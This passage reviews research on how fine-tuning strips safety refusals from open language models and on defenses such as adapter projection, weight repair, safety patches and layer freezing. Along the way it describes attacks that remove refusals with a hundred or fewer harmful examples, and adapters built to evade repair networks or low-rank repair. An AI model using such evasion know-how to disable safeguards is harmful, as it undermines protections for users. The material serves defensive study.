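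The right threshold varies between models. Hsu and colleagues got good results by correcting about 11% of the layers in Llama 2-Chat, but needed to correct up to 35% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes tuning the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 when applying Safe LoRA to other Llama and Qwen models.

### A gradual correction

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replace this all-or-nothing choice with a gradual reduction. They use the main output directions of V, as Safe LoRA does, and also its main input directions, which determine what the layer responds to. This divides the adapter's update into four parts, depending on whether each part matches V in its inputs, its outputs, both or neither. The method leaves the part that matches in both unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

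γ = 1 / (1 + E / (E_match + 0.05 E_total))

E is the sum of the squared entries in the part being reduced, E_match is the same sum for the part that matches in both, and E_total is the sum for the whole update.

Suppose E_total is 100 and E_match is 40. A suspect part with an E of 10 keeps 82% of its strength, while one with an E of 40 keeps 53%. If a suspect part makes up nearly the whole update, it keeps only about 5%. The method therefore needs no threshold and never removes a part entirely. Its final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

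The researchers tested the method on adapters trained on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful ones. They measured attack success on AdvBench by searching replies for refusal phrases, and they measured task performance on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. They also tested RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety update back into the model.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attack success | Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | Gemma 3 4B, attack success | Gemma 3 4B, IFEval |
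|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| RESTA | 5.2% | 66.5% | 6.5% | 63.6% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA kept attack success below the original models' level while preserving more than half of the Llama adapter's improvement on IFEval and all of the Gemma adapter's. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but failed on Llama. The researchers used Safe LoRA's default threshold, and a higher one might have helped.

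Arazzi and colleagues got much weaker results from both methods. On average across adapters for eight professional fields, such as law and chemistry, CSULoRA reduced attack success only from 54.1% to 43.6%, and Safe LoRA from 71.4% to 53.7%, using different starting models. One likely reason is that both methods rely on a single estimate of the safe directions for each model. Arazzi and colleagues found that the change needed to make a medical adapter safe had almost nothing in common with the change needed for a legal one. They were promoting a competing method, and each team's method did best in its own tests, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

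### Repairing a downloaded adapter

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither its training data nor the resources to retrain it safely. Arazzi and colleagues developed neural weight translation for this situation. It uses neural networks that take an adapter's weights as input and produce a safer version.

To train these networks, the researchers made pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair learned only a professional subject, while the other learned the same subject along with safety examples. The networks learned to turn the unsafe version into the safe one. One network makes cautious changes that preserve the adapter's knowledge, and another makes aggressive changes that favor safety. A third looks at simple statistics of each matrix and decides how to blend the two results:

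W_repaired = (1 − g) W_cautious + g W_aggressive

where g is between 0 and 1.

When used alone, the aggressive network reduced accuracy on professional questions by an average of 23 percentage points, mainly because the models refused harmless questions. The blended version lost only 3.7 points, close to the 2.8 points lost by adapters that had received safety examples from the start.

The researchers tested seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Repair cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%. They reported 88% knowledge retention, which measures how closely the repaired model's answers resembled the unrepaired model's, not how many were correct. When they left a whole subject out of the training pairs, attack success on that subject rose by at most about seven points.

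Repair was less effective on adapters made by other people. The researchers downloaded 14 from Hugging Face, including some whose publishers had deliberately removed refusals. On 1,000 harmful prompts, repair reduced the share of replies that were both coherent and harmful from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters became safer, but two became slightly more harmful. Repair also changed 61 safe replies into harmful ones, while changing 207 harmful replies into safe ones. A user could not assume that a repaired adapter was safe without testing it.

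The main experiments attached the adapters to base models, which have no refusals to begin with, so they measured how well repair could supply the refusals that a responsibly trained adapter would have added. Each underlying model needs its own set of translation networks, so repairing adapters for a chat model would require networks trained for that model.

### Patching a whole fine-tuned model

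Many downloads are complete fine-tuned models with no separate adapter to correct. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, repair these models by adding a small patch, which they make once from the original chat model and reuse on its descendants. They find a safety direction in each layer by comparing the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then change the layer's weights to

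W' = W + λv(vᵀW)

where v is the safety direction, with a length of 1, and λ sets the strength of the patch. The change has rank 1. It strengthens whatever the layer already writes along v by a factor of 1 + λ, so a λ of 0.2 makes that signal 20% stronger. No training is necessary, and the patch can be stored as an ordinary adapter file.

Han and Takahashi tested 20 fine-tuned models, nearly all from public hubs, across four families. They scored each from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average change in points after patching.

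| Original chat model | Fine-tuned models | Safety | Cyber safety | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patched models were safer on average, but they also refused more harmless requests, especially in the larger families. They were far from fully safe, with average safety scores between 58 and 68. Three of the eight small Llama models became worse overall.

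On those eight models, RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points and made the models slightly more likely to accept harmless requests. Another method, SafetyLock, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points and general ability by 6.2 points. The best choice therefore depends on how much excessive refusal a user can tolerate.

The choice of harmless prompts used to find the safety direction had a large effect. When Han and Takahashi replaced their original set with Alpaca instructions, the change in one Qwen model's acceptance of harmless requests went from a 4.2-point loss to a 4.5-point gain, but its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

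The smaller differences are also hard to trust. Three language models judged the replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For the small models, using a single judge could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss.

### Who has to cooperate

These methods suit people who want a safe model. A hospital could correct an adapter it trained on medical records, and a company could patch a downloaded model before giving customers access. People who can only send prompts to the system cannot remove the patch, though they may still find a jailbreak. Han and Takahashi did not test attacks designed to defeat their patch.

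A provider that offers fine-tuning through its own interface is in the strongest position because it could correct every customer's adapter automatically and never release the weights. Customers could then not skip or undo the correction.

Anyone who holds the weights can leave out a safety adapter that is a separate file, or fine-tune the model again if the developer has merged the adapter. The adapter that removed nearly all of Llama 2-Chat's refusals overcame far more extensive safety training than most of these patches provide. A safety patch also reveals a direction that influences refusal. Han and Takahashi warn that an attacker could use this information to weaken a model's safeguards, and they recommend controlling who gets the patches.

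A public hub that repaired every uploaded adapter would protect users from careless publishers, but a determined publisher could evade the repair. Arazzi and colleagues tested this by designing an adapter to defeat their own translation networks. After repair, the model answered 85.0% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the evasion. The attack left a recognizable pattern in the weights, but the researchers did not build a detector for it. Stopping someone who controls the weights would require refusals that survive further training, and none of these repair methods is designed to provide that.

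## Where in the weights does refusal sit, and can that place be protected?

Researchers can locate parts of a chat model that its refusals depend on. Protecting those parts helps when a few harmful examples get into the training data by accident, but it fails when someone deliberately trains the model on a hundred harmful examples, because the model can lose its refusals through changes to other parts. It is less clear whether any part of the weights serves only safety. Two studies reach opposite conclusions from largely compatible measurements.

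### Separating safety from general ability

A model has to process what a request means before it can refuse, so many of the weights that refusal depends on are necessary for everything else too. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat for weights that matter for refusal and little else.

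They used two sets of text. One paired harmful requests with the model's own refusals, and the other paired everyday instructions with helpful answers. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss L on each set would change if w were zero:

importance = |w · ∂L/∂w|

They averaged this over the examples, took the weights that ranked high for refusals, and dropped any that also ranked high for everyday answers.

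They treated directions in a similar way. For each weight matrix, they found the output directions that carried most of the signal when the model was refusing, and did the same for everyday answers. They then subtracted the part of each refusal direction that lay along the everyday ones. For example, if a refusal direction points northeast and an everyday direction points east, only the northward part remains. They called the remaining directions the safety-critical ranks.

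Wei and colleagues put the remainder at about 3% of the weights, or about 2.5% of the ranks, which is fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in a matrix. In one test on the smaller model, removing safety-critical ranks raised the attack success rate to 71% in ordinary use and 97% with a suffix designed to get around refusals. Average accuracy on six language tests stayed at 58%.

Without the subtraction, removing the single most important direction for refusal lowered accuracy to 38%, about what guessing would achieve on these tests. The direction that mattered most for refusal was therefore also essential to the model's accuracy.

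The 2.5% figure measures how much the researchers had to remove to stop most refusals, not how much of the model takes part in refusing. It also comes from one model family, and the researchers measured attack success only by searching for refusal phrases.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the most safety-critical weights would protect the model during fine-tuning on small samples of the harmless Alpaca data. With 10 examples, freezing about two thirds of all weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the same freeze cut it only from 94% to 89%. They suspected that fine-tuning had created new pathways around the original refusal mechanism.

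### One refusal direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in the activations controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Matrices in many layers can write to that direction, so refusal need not sit in one place in the weights.

Later work has complicated the finding. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that represents harmfulness from one that produces refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

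*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared activation directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing the activations along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

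Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30–50% of incomplete or impossible requests. A single direction can therefore control safety refusals without accounting for all of a model's refusals.

### Do the strongest directions belong to safety?

If safety had its own directions in the weights, a developer could fine-tune a model without disturbing them. Several defenses depend on some version of this idea, including Safe LoRA and the "safety subspace" in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026). A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions, just as two directions define a plane.

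Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They built candidate safety subspaces from the strongest singular directions of two kinds of weight update. One was the difference between a base model and its chat version, which Safe LoRA also uses. The other came from training the base model only on safe replies.

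They then trained models on math problems and, separately, on harmful questions and answers. They projected each new update Δ onto a candidate subspace and measured the share of the update's energy that survived:

E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here PΔ is the projected update. For the earlier example update (3, 4), keeping only the horizontal part preserves 9/25, or 36%, of the energy.

The researchers ran two controls. One replaced the strongest directions with randomly chosen singular directions from the same update, and the other used directions from a random matrix. If the strongest directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have lined up with them more than math training did.

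The share of energy kept was about the same for math, harmful data and both controls. But the strongest directions changed the model's behavior more for the same amount of energy. Keeping them increased both the benefit of math training and the damage from harmful training.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model when they kept half of the possible directions. The harm score runs from 1 to 5.

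| Part of the update applied | Math accuracy | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 47% | 1.55 |
| Strongest half of the directions | 55% | 1.80 |
| Random half of the same directions | 53% | 1.63 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 52% | 1.68 |
| The whole update | 60% | 2.16 |

These differences are small, partly because the mixture did not make the model very harmful. That also made it hard to tell whether a filter could remove the harm selectively.

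Ponkshe and colleagues then tried the reverse, filtering out the strongest directions, which were the supposed safety directions, and keeping the rest. Accuracy fell faster than when they discarded random directions, while harm fell at about the same rate. They conclude that any kind of training has a large effect along these directions.

They also found that, in the ordinary chat models, the strongest directions of the harmful update overlapped most with those of the math update. If safety training and harmful training changed the same safety-specific part of the model in opposite ways, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the safety update.

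A comparison of activations gave a similar result: two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with math prompts. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because two groups of points can spread across the same plane and still lie on opposite sides of a line. An overlap test would show that both groups span the plane, while a simple classifier could tell them apart.

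### Do the two studies conflict?

The measurements from Wei's and Ponkshe's teams mostly agree. Both teams found that the strongest safety-related directions are shared with general ability. Wei's team isolated a small safety-critical part only by subtracting everything that everyday answers used, while Ponkshe's team tested candidate subspaces without that subtraction. Where the teams disagree, it is partly because they were examining different things.

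The experiments also measured different things. Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished chat model to see which ones it needed to refuse requests, while Ponkshe and colleagues looked at where later training changes a model. A small part of the weights can be necessary for refusal even though harmful training doesn't have to change it, so protecting that part won't necessarily preserve refusal. The failed freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation.

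The broader conclusions do conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues write that no region of weight space can be isolated specifically for safety, though they tested only a few candidate subspaces. Wei and colleagues did isolate a region whose removal mainly affected refusal, at least in Llama 2-Chat. A direct test would project harmful and useful updates onto that region in all five models, using the same random controls. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) suggests another option, rewriting the weights in a form that makes safety and new skills easier to separate.

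### What remains after refusal disappears

Lee, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) ran the most thorough test of protecting a location in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They studied six chat models from four families: Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B (built on Llama), OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B. They trained adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three runs of each. The original models refused 91–100% of AdvBench requests. After training on 100 examples, they refused at most 6%.

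The researchers first checked whether the damaged models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged version. The probes' AUC on the damaged models was between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. In 67 of 72 tests, the probe beat a classifier that only counted the words in the prompts.

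So the models had stopped refusing even though their activations still carried information about which requests were harmful. But little of that information came from safety training. Base models, which had received none, separated the same prompts almost as well, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their chat versions.

Harmful training also shifted the probe's scores for all prompts together, which preserved their order but made the original cutoff unreliable. In 49 of the 72 tests, the old cutoff classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly. Resetting it with harmless prompts recovered part of the accuracy. Such a reset might help someone build a detector, but it would not make the model refuse again.

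### Finding the damage with patches

To find out where refusal breaks down, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged versions of a model on identical text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's, for the prompt and for every new token of the reply. The damaged model's remaining layers then ran on these activations. If the model refused again, those later layers could still produce refusal when given the right input.

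Refusal returned abruptly as the researchers moved the patch to later layers. In one set of Llama models, which have 32 layers numbered from 0, the refusal rate was 0–5% when they patched layer 12, 77–91% at layer 15, and 90–93% at layer 18. They defined the transition depth as the earliest tested layer at which refusal reached half its maximum. In all six models, the transition was deeper after fine-tuning on 100 examples than after fine-tuning on the smallest number that had removed refusals.

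Patching in clean activations from a harmless prompt produced refusals at most 10% of the time, while activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals in the middle layers. The effect therefore depended on what the activations represented, rather than on foreign activations confusing the model into refusing.

How well a single direction captures the lost refusal signal depends on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, restoring only the main direction of difference between clean and damaged activations achieved 89–100% of the full patch's effect. In Llama and Yi, it achieved 0–39%.

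### Freezing the layers

The patching results suggest a defense. If the important damage lies in the earlier layers, a company that fine-tunes models for customers could freeze those layers and train only the later ones. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) had proposed a related method, which freezes a band of middle layers that seemed crucial for recognizing malicious requests.

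Lee and colleagues repeated their harmful training with every layer up to the transition depth frozen. For Llama, this meant freezing 18 of the 32 layers. Even so, after training on 100 harmful examples, all six models refused at most 4% of requests.

Full fine-tuning gave the same result on Llama, so the failure isn't specific to adapters. Freezing the bands of layers reported in *Safety Layers* didn't work either. Refusal on four of that paper's models was between 0% and 19%, no better than after freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. That paper's tests used backdoor data or ordinary instructions, so the new result shows a limit of the method but doesn't contradict its earlier success.

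Freezing did make the replies less harmful. Llama Guard rated fewer of them unsafe in all six models, with the largest drop in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo, from 89–95% to 23–63%. Safe replies with no standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of the total. Some restated the request and added that it was illegal. Counting refusal phrases therefore somewhat understates how much freezing helped.

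With fewer harmful examples, freezing layers could preserve the refusals themselves. The table gives the share of requests refused, as a range over three runs. The last column gives the results of freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

| Model | Harmful examples | Original | No freeze | Identified layers frozen | Other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 92–96% | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
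| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 99–100% | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 97–99% | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 10 | 93–94% | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

For Llama and the smaller OLMo, freezing the identified layers clearly protected refusals better than freezing other layers. For Yi, freezing other layers worked almost as well, so its result is weak evidence about where refusal sits. The larger OLMo is left out of the comparison because 5 or 10 examples did not remove its refusals even with no layers frozen. On Llama, the protection still held at 10 examples but had failed by 25.

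A company is more likely to receive a mixture of useful and harmful data. When Llama was trained on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful, it refused 74–92% of harmful requests with the freeze and 0–10% without it. It still learned its task with the freeze. When the harmful share rose to 15%, Llama refused only 8–14% even with the freeze. Freezing can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but a malicious customer can include more.

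### Where the damage goes

Lee and colleagues then patched the models they had trained with frozen layers. In Llama, freezing layers 0 to 17 moved the transition from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at layer 15, because training could still change that layer. In the other five models, the transition appeared two to nine layers above the frozen layers. Harmful training had removed the refusals through different layers.

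They then froze all but the last one or two layers. Four of the six models still lost nearly all their refusals. The two OLMo models kept 33–96%, and the larger one gave no unsafe replies when only its final layer was trainable. But freezing almost the whole model leaves little room for useful training. Protecting only the later layers didn't work either, because training the four earliest layers alone reduced refusals to 32% or less in every model.

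These results explain how the patching experiment can correctly locate the damage and still be a poor guide to where to put a defense. Patching shows how one completed round of training removed refusal, but not which other changes would have done the same.

### Removing the damage afterward

A defender who has both the original and the damaged model can subtract one from the other to obtain the weight update. Lee and colleagues tried repairing the damage by removing the update's two strongest singular directions in each matrix. On four models, this restored refusals to 76–100%, while removing two random directions never restored them above 26%. Random directions also take away less of the update, so the comparison does not prove that it matters which directions are removed, apart from how much of the update they carry.

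Across 12 runs on three of the models, the repair raised AdvBench refusals from 1% to 94%, close to the original 95.5%. On two other lists of harmful requests, the repaired models refused about 81–82%, compared with 88–94% originally. They refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, so the repair did not depend on making them refuse everything.

These successes all came from short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate after such a run. It restored 74% when training also changed the model's other main matrices, and 35% when that training also ran longer. Someone could easily make both changes without knowing that the defense exists.

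An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely. The researchers trained an adapter that spread its update almost evenly over the available directions, so the top two carried only a small part of it, and the model still refused nothing after the repair.

That adapter was easy to recognize. The researchers measured how evenly each update was spread with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

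Here the σᵢ are the singular values of the update. Four equal values give a ratio of 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.12. Dividing the ratio by the adapter's rank gives a score of at most 1. The evenly spread adapters scored about 0.97, while the highest score among 75 harmless adapters was 0.55.

But most repair failures came from adapters that looked normal to the detector. When set to flag about 5% of harmless adapters, it caught only 3 of 14 failures on Llama. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes. So a defender could apply the repair, see no warning and still have a model that answered harmful requests.

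It's also hard to know how many directions to remove. In adapters that mixed harmful and useful data, removing four restored refusals to 98–100%, but sometimes one or two would have been enough. None of the statistics the researchers tried identified the right number in advance. Their measures of lost usefulness also differed sharply. After the smallest successful repair, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting good answers, but only 28% of their improvement in how closely the text they wrote matched reference answers.

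The same experiments help explain how projection defenses work by comparing a version of Safe LoRA's projection with simply shrinking the update by the same amount. The projection restored more refusals after ordinary harmful training, but shrinking worked just as well against the attacks designed to evade the two-direction repair.

Lee and colleagues used one collection of harmful data, never more than 100 examples, and tested the deliberate evasions only on Llama, so their positive results may not extend to other training data. The failures are stronger evidence because one successful attack shows that a defense can be beaten. Lee and colleagues recommend testing such defenses against attackers who know how the defenses work, and reporting how much harmful data it takes to break them.

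### A geometric account

The relocated damage came from deliberately harmful training, but harmless training can also damage safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They start from the idea that small changes along a few sensitive directions can greatly alter a model's safe behavior, while changes of the same size in most other directions barely affect it.

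They measure a safety skill by the average log probability that the model gives to ideal replies. They assume that the original model is already perfect at this skill, so that its reply probabilities match the ideal ones exactly. No real chat model meets this condition, though the researchers say their main results also hold under weaker ones. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of skill is then approximately

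½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Along a single direction, the formula becomes ½λx², where x is the distance moved and λ is the sensitivity. A move of 0.1 gives 0.5 when λ is 100, but 0.00005 when λ is 0.01.

Springer and colleagues argue that training on harmless data can do damage because the weights follow a path that can bend toward the sensitive directions. An update in a random direction would almost never do much damage. In a model with a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, only about a millionth of the update's squared length would fall along the sensitive ones.

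This happens under what they call the alignment instability condition, which has three parts. The skill depends mainly on a few sensitive directions, fine-tuning starts out almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns its gradient toward them as training proceeds.

An invented example with two weights shows how this works. Let y be the sensitive weight and x a harmless one, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

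L = −x − xy

Training follows the downhill slope, so x changes at a rate of 1 + y and y at a rate of x. Since x starts at zero, only x changes at first, and safety seems secure. But as x grows, y starts to change too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

The damage is ½λy², or λt⁴/8. It grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short training run makes the damage about 16 times as large. If training had moved directly along the sensitive direction from the start, doubling the time would have made the damage only about four times as large. A safety test early in training could therefore find almost no damage before safety declines rapidly.

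Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast for a short time when all three parts of the condition hold. The result applies to real models and tasks only if they meet that condition, though the paper calls it structurally inevitable. The proof also treats training as a smooth path, whereas actual training moves in separate steps, each based on a small batch of examples.

The experiments support only part of the account. The researchers estimated F from 100 safe replies and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. This fits the first part of the condition, but an estimate from so few replies tends to look concentrated anyway. The researchers also note that neural networks generally have a few very sensitive directions, so these directions may matter for most kinds of learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues concluded, and not just for safety.

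They then fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets. For each one, they calculated an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, where Δw is the weight change after training. With full fine-tuning, the score usually distinguished datasets that made the models much more harmful from those that did not. But three of the four more damaging datasets contained openly harmful examples or bad medical and financial advice, and the score missed the fourth, a set of Alpaca instructions that looked harmless.

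The account is weakest for adapters, because the overlap score did not clearly track their harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions may have changed which directions were sensitive. Two Llama adapters are also counterexamples to the claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Trained on math and on dialogue summaries, they had harm scores of 1.10 out of 5, compared with 1.11 for the original model.

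The researchers did not measure the bending because calculating the necessary curvature required too much computation. Their overlap score uses only the finished update, so it cannot show whether the training path turned toward the sensitive directions partway through or headed toward them from the start. To test the fourth-power law, someone would have to record a model's movement along those directions throughout a harmless training run and compare that movement with the decline in the model's safety.

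## Does easy removal show that alignment is shallow?

A small update can disable a behavior that depends on a great deal of other computation, so easy removal of a model's refusals does not show that safety training changed little inside the model. Comparisons of models before and after safety training provide better evidence for shallowness. They suggest that in many chat models this training mainly changed how replies begin, and that it built on the base model's existing ability to recognize harmful requests.

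### Four meanings of "shallow"

Researchers use "shallow" or "superficial" for at least four different claims:

- The behavior is cheap to reverse, so someone can undo it with little data, money or computing power.
- Changing the weights along a few directions is enough to alter the behavior.
- Training changed only the first words of the model's answers.
- Training changed the style of the answers and left the model's knowledge intact.

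A behavior can be shallow in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every question in French. This is a change of style, and a little more training would probably reverse it, but it affects every word of every answer.

### The argument from removal

People who conclude from adapter experiments that alignment is shallow rarely spell out the steps. The argument seems to need four premises:

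1. A low-rank adapter can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusals.
2. If a low-rank update can remove a behavior, the training that produced the behavior made only a small change to the model.
3. A small change to a model's weights is a shallow one.
4. Whatever is true of refusal is true of alignment in general.

The experiments on Llama 2-Chat and later models support premise 1 well. But "low-rank" can be misleading, because even a rank-1 adapter can hold a lot of information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) put a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it to memorize random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns that would make them easier to store. The 550,000 trainable parameters stored about 1.2 million bits, and the total was still rising when it was measured. So a rank-1 adapter changes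 each matrix in only one direction, but the combined change across all the matrices can be complicated.

Premise 2 is the weakest step, as a toy case shows. Imagine a layer that receives two numbers, one for the model's relevant knowledge and one for how harmful the request seems. For some harmful request, the knowledge is 3 and the harm signal is 2. The layer's matrix, diag(1, 2), leaves the first number unchanged and doubles the second:

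diag(1, 2) × (3, 2) = (3, 4)

The first output pushes the model to answer and the second pushes it to refuse. Since 4 is larger than 3, the model refuses. Now add the rank-one update diag(0, −2):

diag(1, 0) × (3, 2) = (3, 0)

The model now answers. The earlier layers still compute a harm signal of 2, but it no longer affects the output. A much smaller update, diag(0, −0.6), would also make the model answer, because it would lower the push toward refusal to 2.8.

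The same update would disconnect the harm signal whether the earlier layers compute it in a simple way or with billions of weights. We therefore can't infer from the rank of the update how much computation the refusal depends on. Real models resemble the toy case in at least one respect, since their activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after they stop refusing.

The toy case also doesn't show where the harm signal came from. Safety training might have created it, or might only have raised the weight of a signal that pretraining created, from 0 to 2 in the matrix. That second change would be shallow in an important sense, but removing the refusals would look the same either way. Researchers have to examine the base model to tell which happened.

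Premise 2 also gives absurd results for other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the single most important direction for refusal from the matrices of Llama 2-Chat, the model's general accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. By Premise 2, the model's general ability would therefore be shallow. Refusal is different in that an adapter can remove it and leave most other abilities in place. This shows that refusal is separable from those abilities, but it doesn't show that refusal is simple.

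### Why erasing facts can take more directions

Erasing many independent facts can require a much higher rank than disconnecting one signal. Suppose a layer stores three facts by linking each of three input directions to its own output direction. The simplest matrix that does this is the 3 by 3 identity matrix, which has rank 3. An update ΔW can lower a matrix's rank by at most its own rank:

rank(W + ΔW) ≥ rank(W) − rank(ΔW)

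A rank-1 update leaves the layer's matrix with a rank of at least 2. Erasing all three links requires a rank-3 update, and erasing 1,000 independent links would require a rank-1,000 update.

A real model might not store its facts so separately. If all its dangerous knowledge had to pass through one shared signal, a rank-one update could block access to that knowledge, though the facts would remain in the weights. A crude update could also corrupt many facts at once, but it would probably damage useful ones too. Refusal may depend on a few shared signals, while knowledge is spread over many directions, which would help explain how an adapter can remove refusals and leave most knowledge in place.

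### Do ordinary tasks need more directions?

If alignment were unusually shallow, it should take fewer directions to change than other things a model learns. But many ordinary tasks also take very few. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this with a method that sets the model's weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

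Here θ₀ is the original weights, z is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads those numbers across the whole model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is roughly how long z has to be for good performance. RoBERTa, an early language model, needed 200 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuning performance at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

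Training a few parameters can also be enough for harder tasks. Morris and colleagues trained only 196 parameters and got 87% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six math tests. If a change is shallow because it needs few trained parameters, then learning to do better at competition math is shallow too. Some researchers would accept that conclusion, but shallowness would then be a general feature of fine-tuning rather than a special weakness of alignment.

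These experiments are an imperfect control because they measure how easily a model learns a task, not how easily it loses one. A closer comparison would use the same adapter and number of examples to remove an ordinary habit, such as solving problems step by step.

### Rank needs a baseline

Researchers can also test whether alignment is special by measuring the rank of the weight update it produces. Earlier studies described fine-tuning updates as nearly full rank, which suggests a diffuse change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) showed that the measured rank depends heavily on the method used to measure it.

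Nearly every real update strictly has full rank, because even its weakest directions have nonzero singular values, so researchers use softer measures of rank. The table applies five of them to an invented matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. A direction's energy is its singular value squared.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 |
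| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is a singular value's share of their sum | 88 |
| Energy rank | Number of the strongest directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 2.0 |

The same matrix seems to use 100 directions or only two, depending on the measure. The first three measures give a lot of weight to the many weak directions, while the last two mostly reflect the strongest ones.

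Altaf addressed this by comparing each result with the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape. A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, so one that is 4,096 wide has a stable rank of about 1,024. The stable ranks of 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found after full fine-tuning are far below that. Those updates used many more directions than a rank-1 adapter but were far more concentrated than a random matrix.

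Altaf then fully fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several kinds of data. The runs in the first four rows below used about the same amount of text. The preference training started from the instruction-trained model. One version of it swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, so there was no consistent preference to learn. Both ranks are percentages of the maximum.

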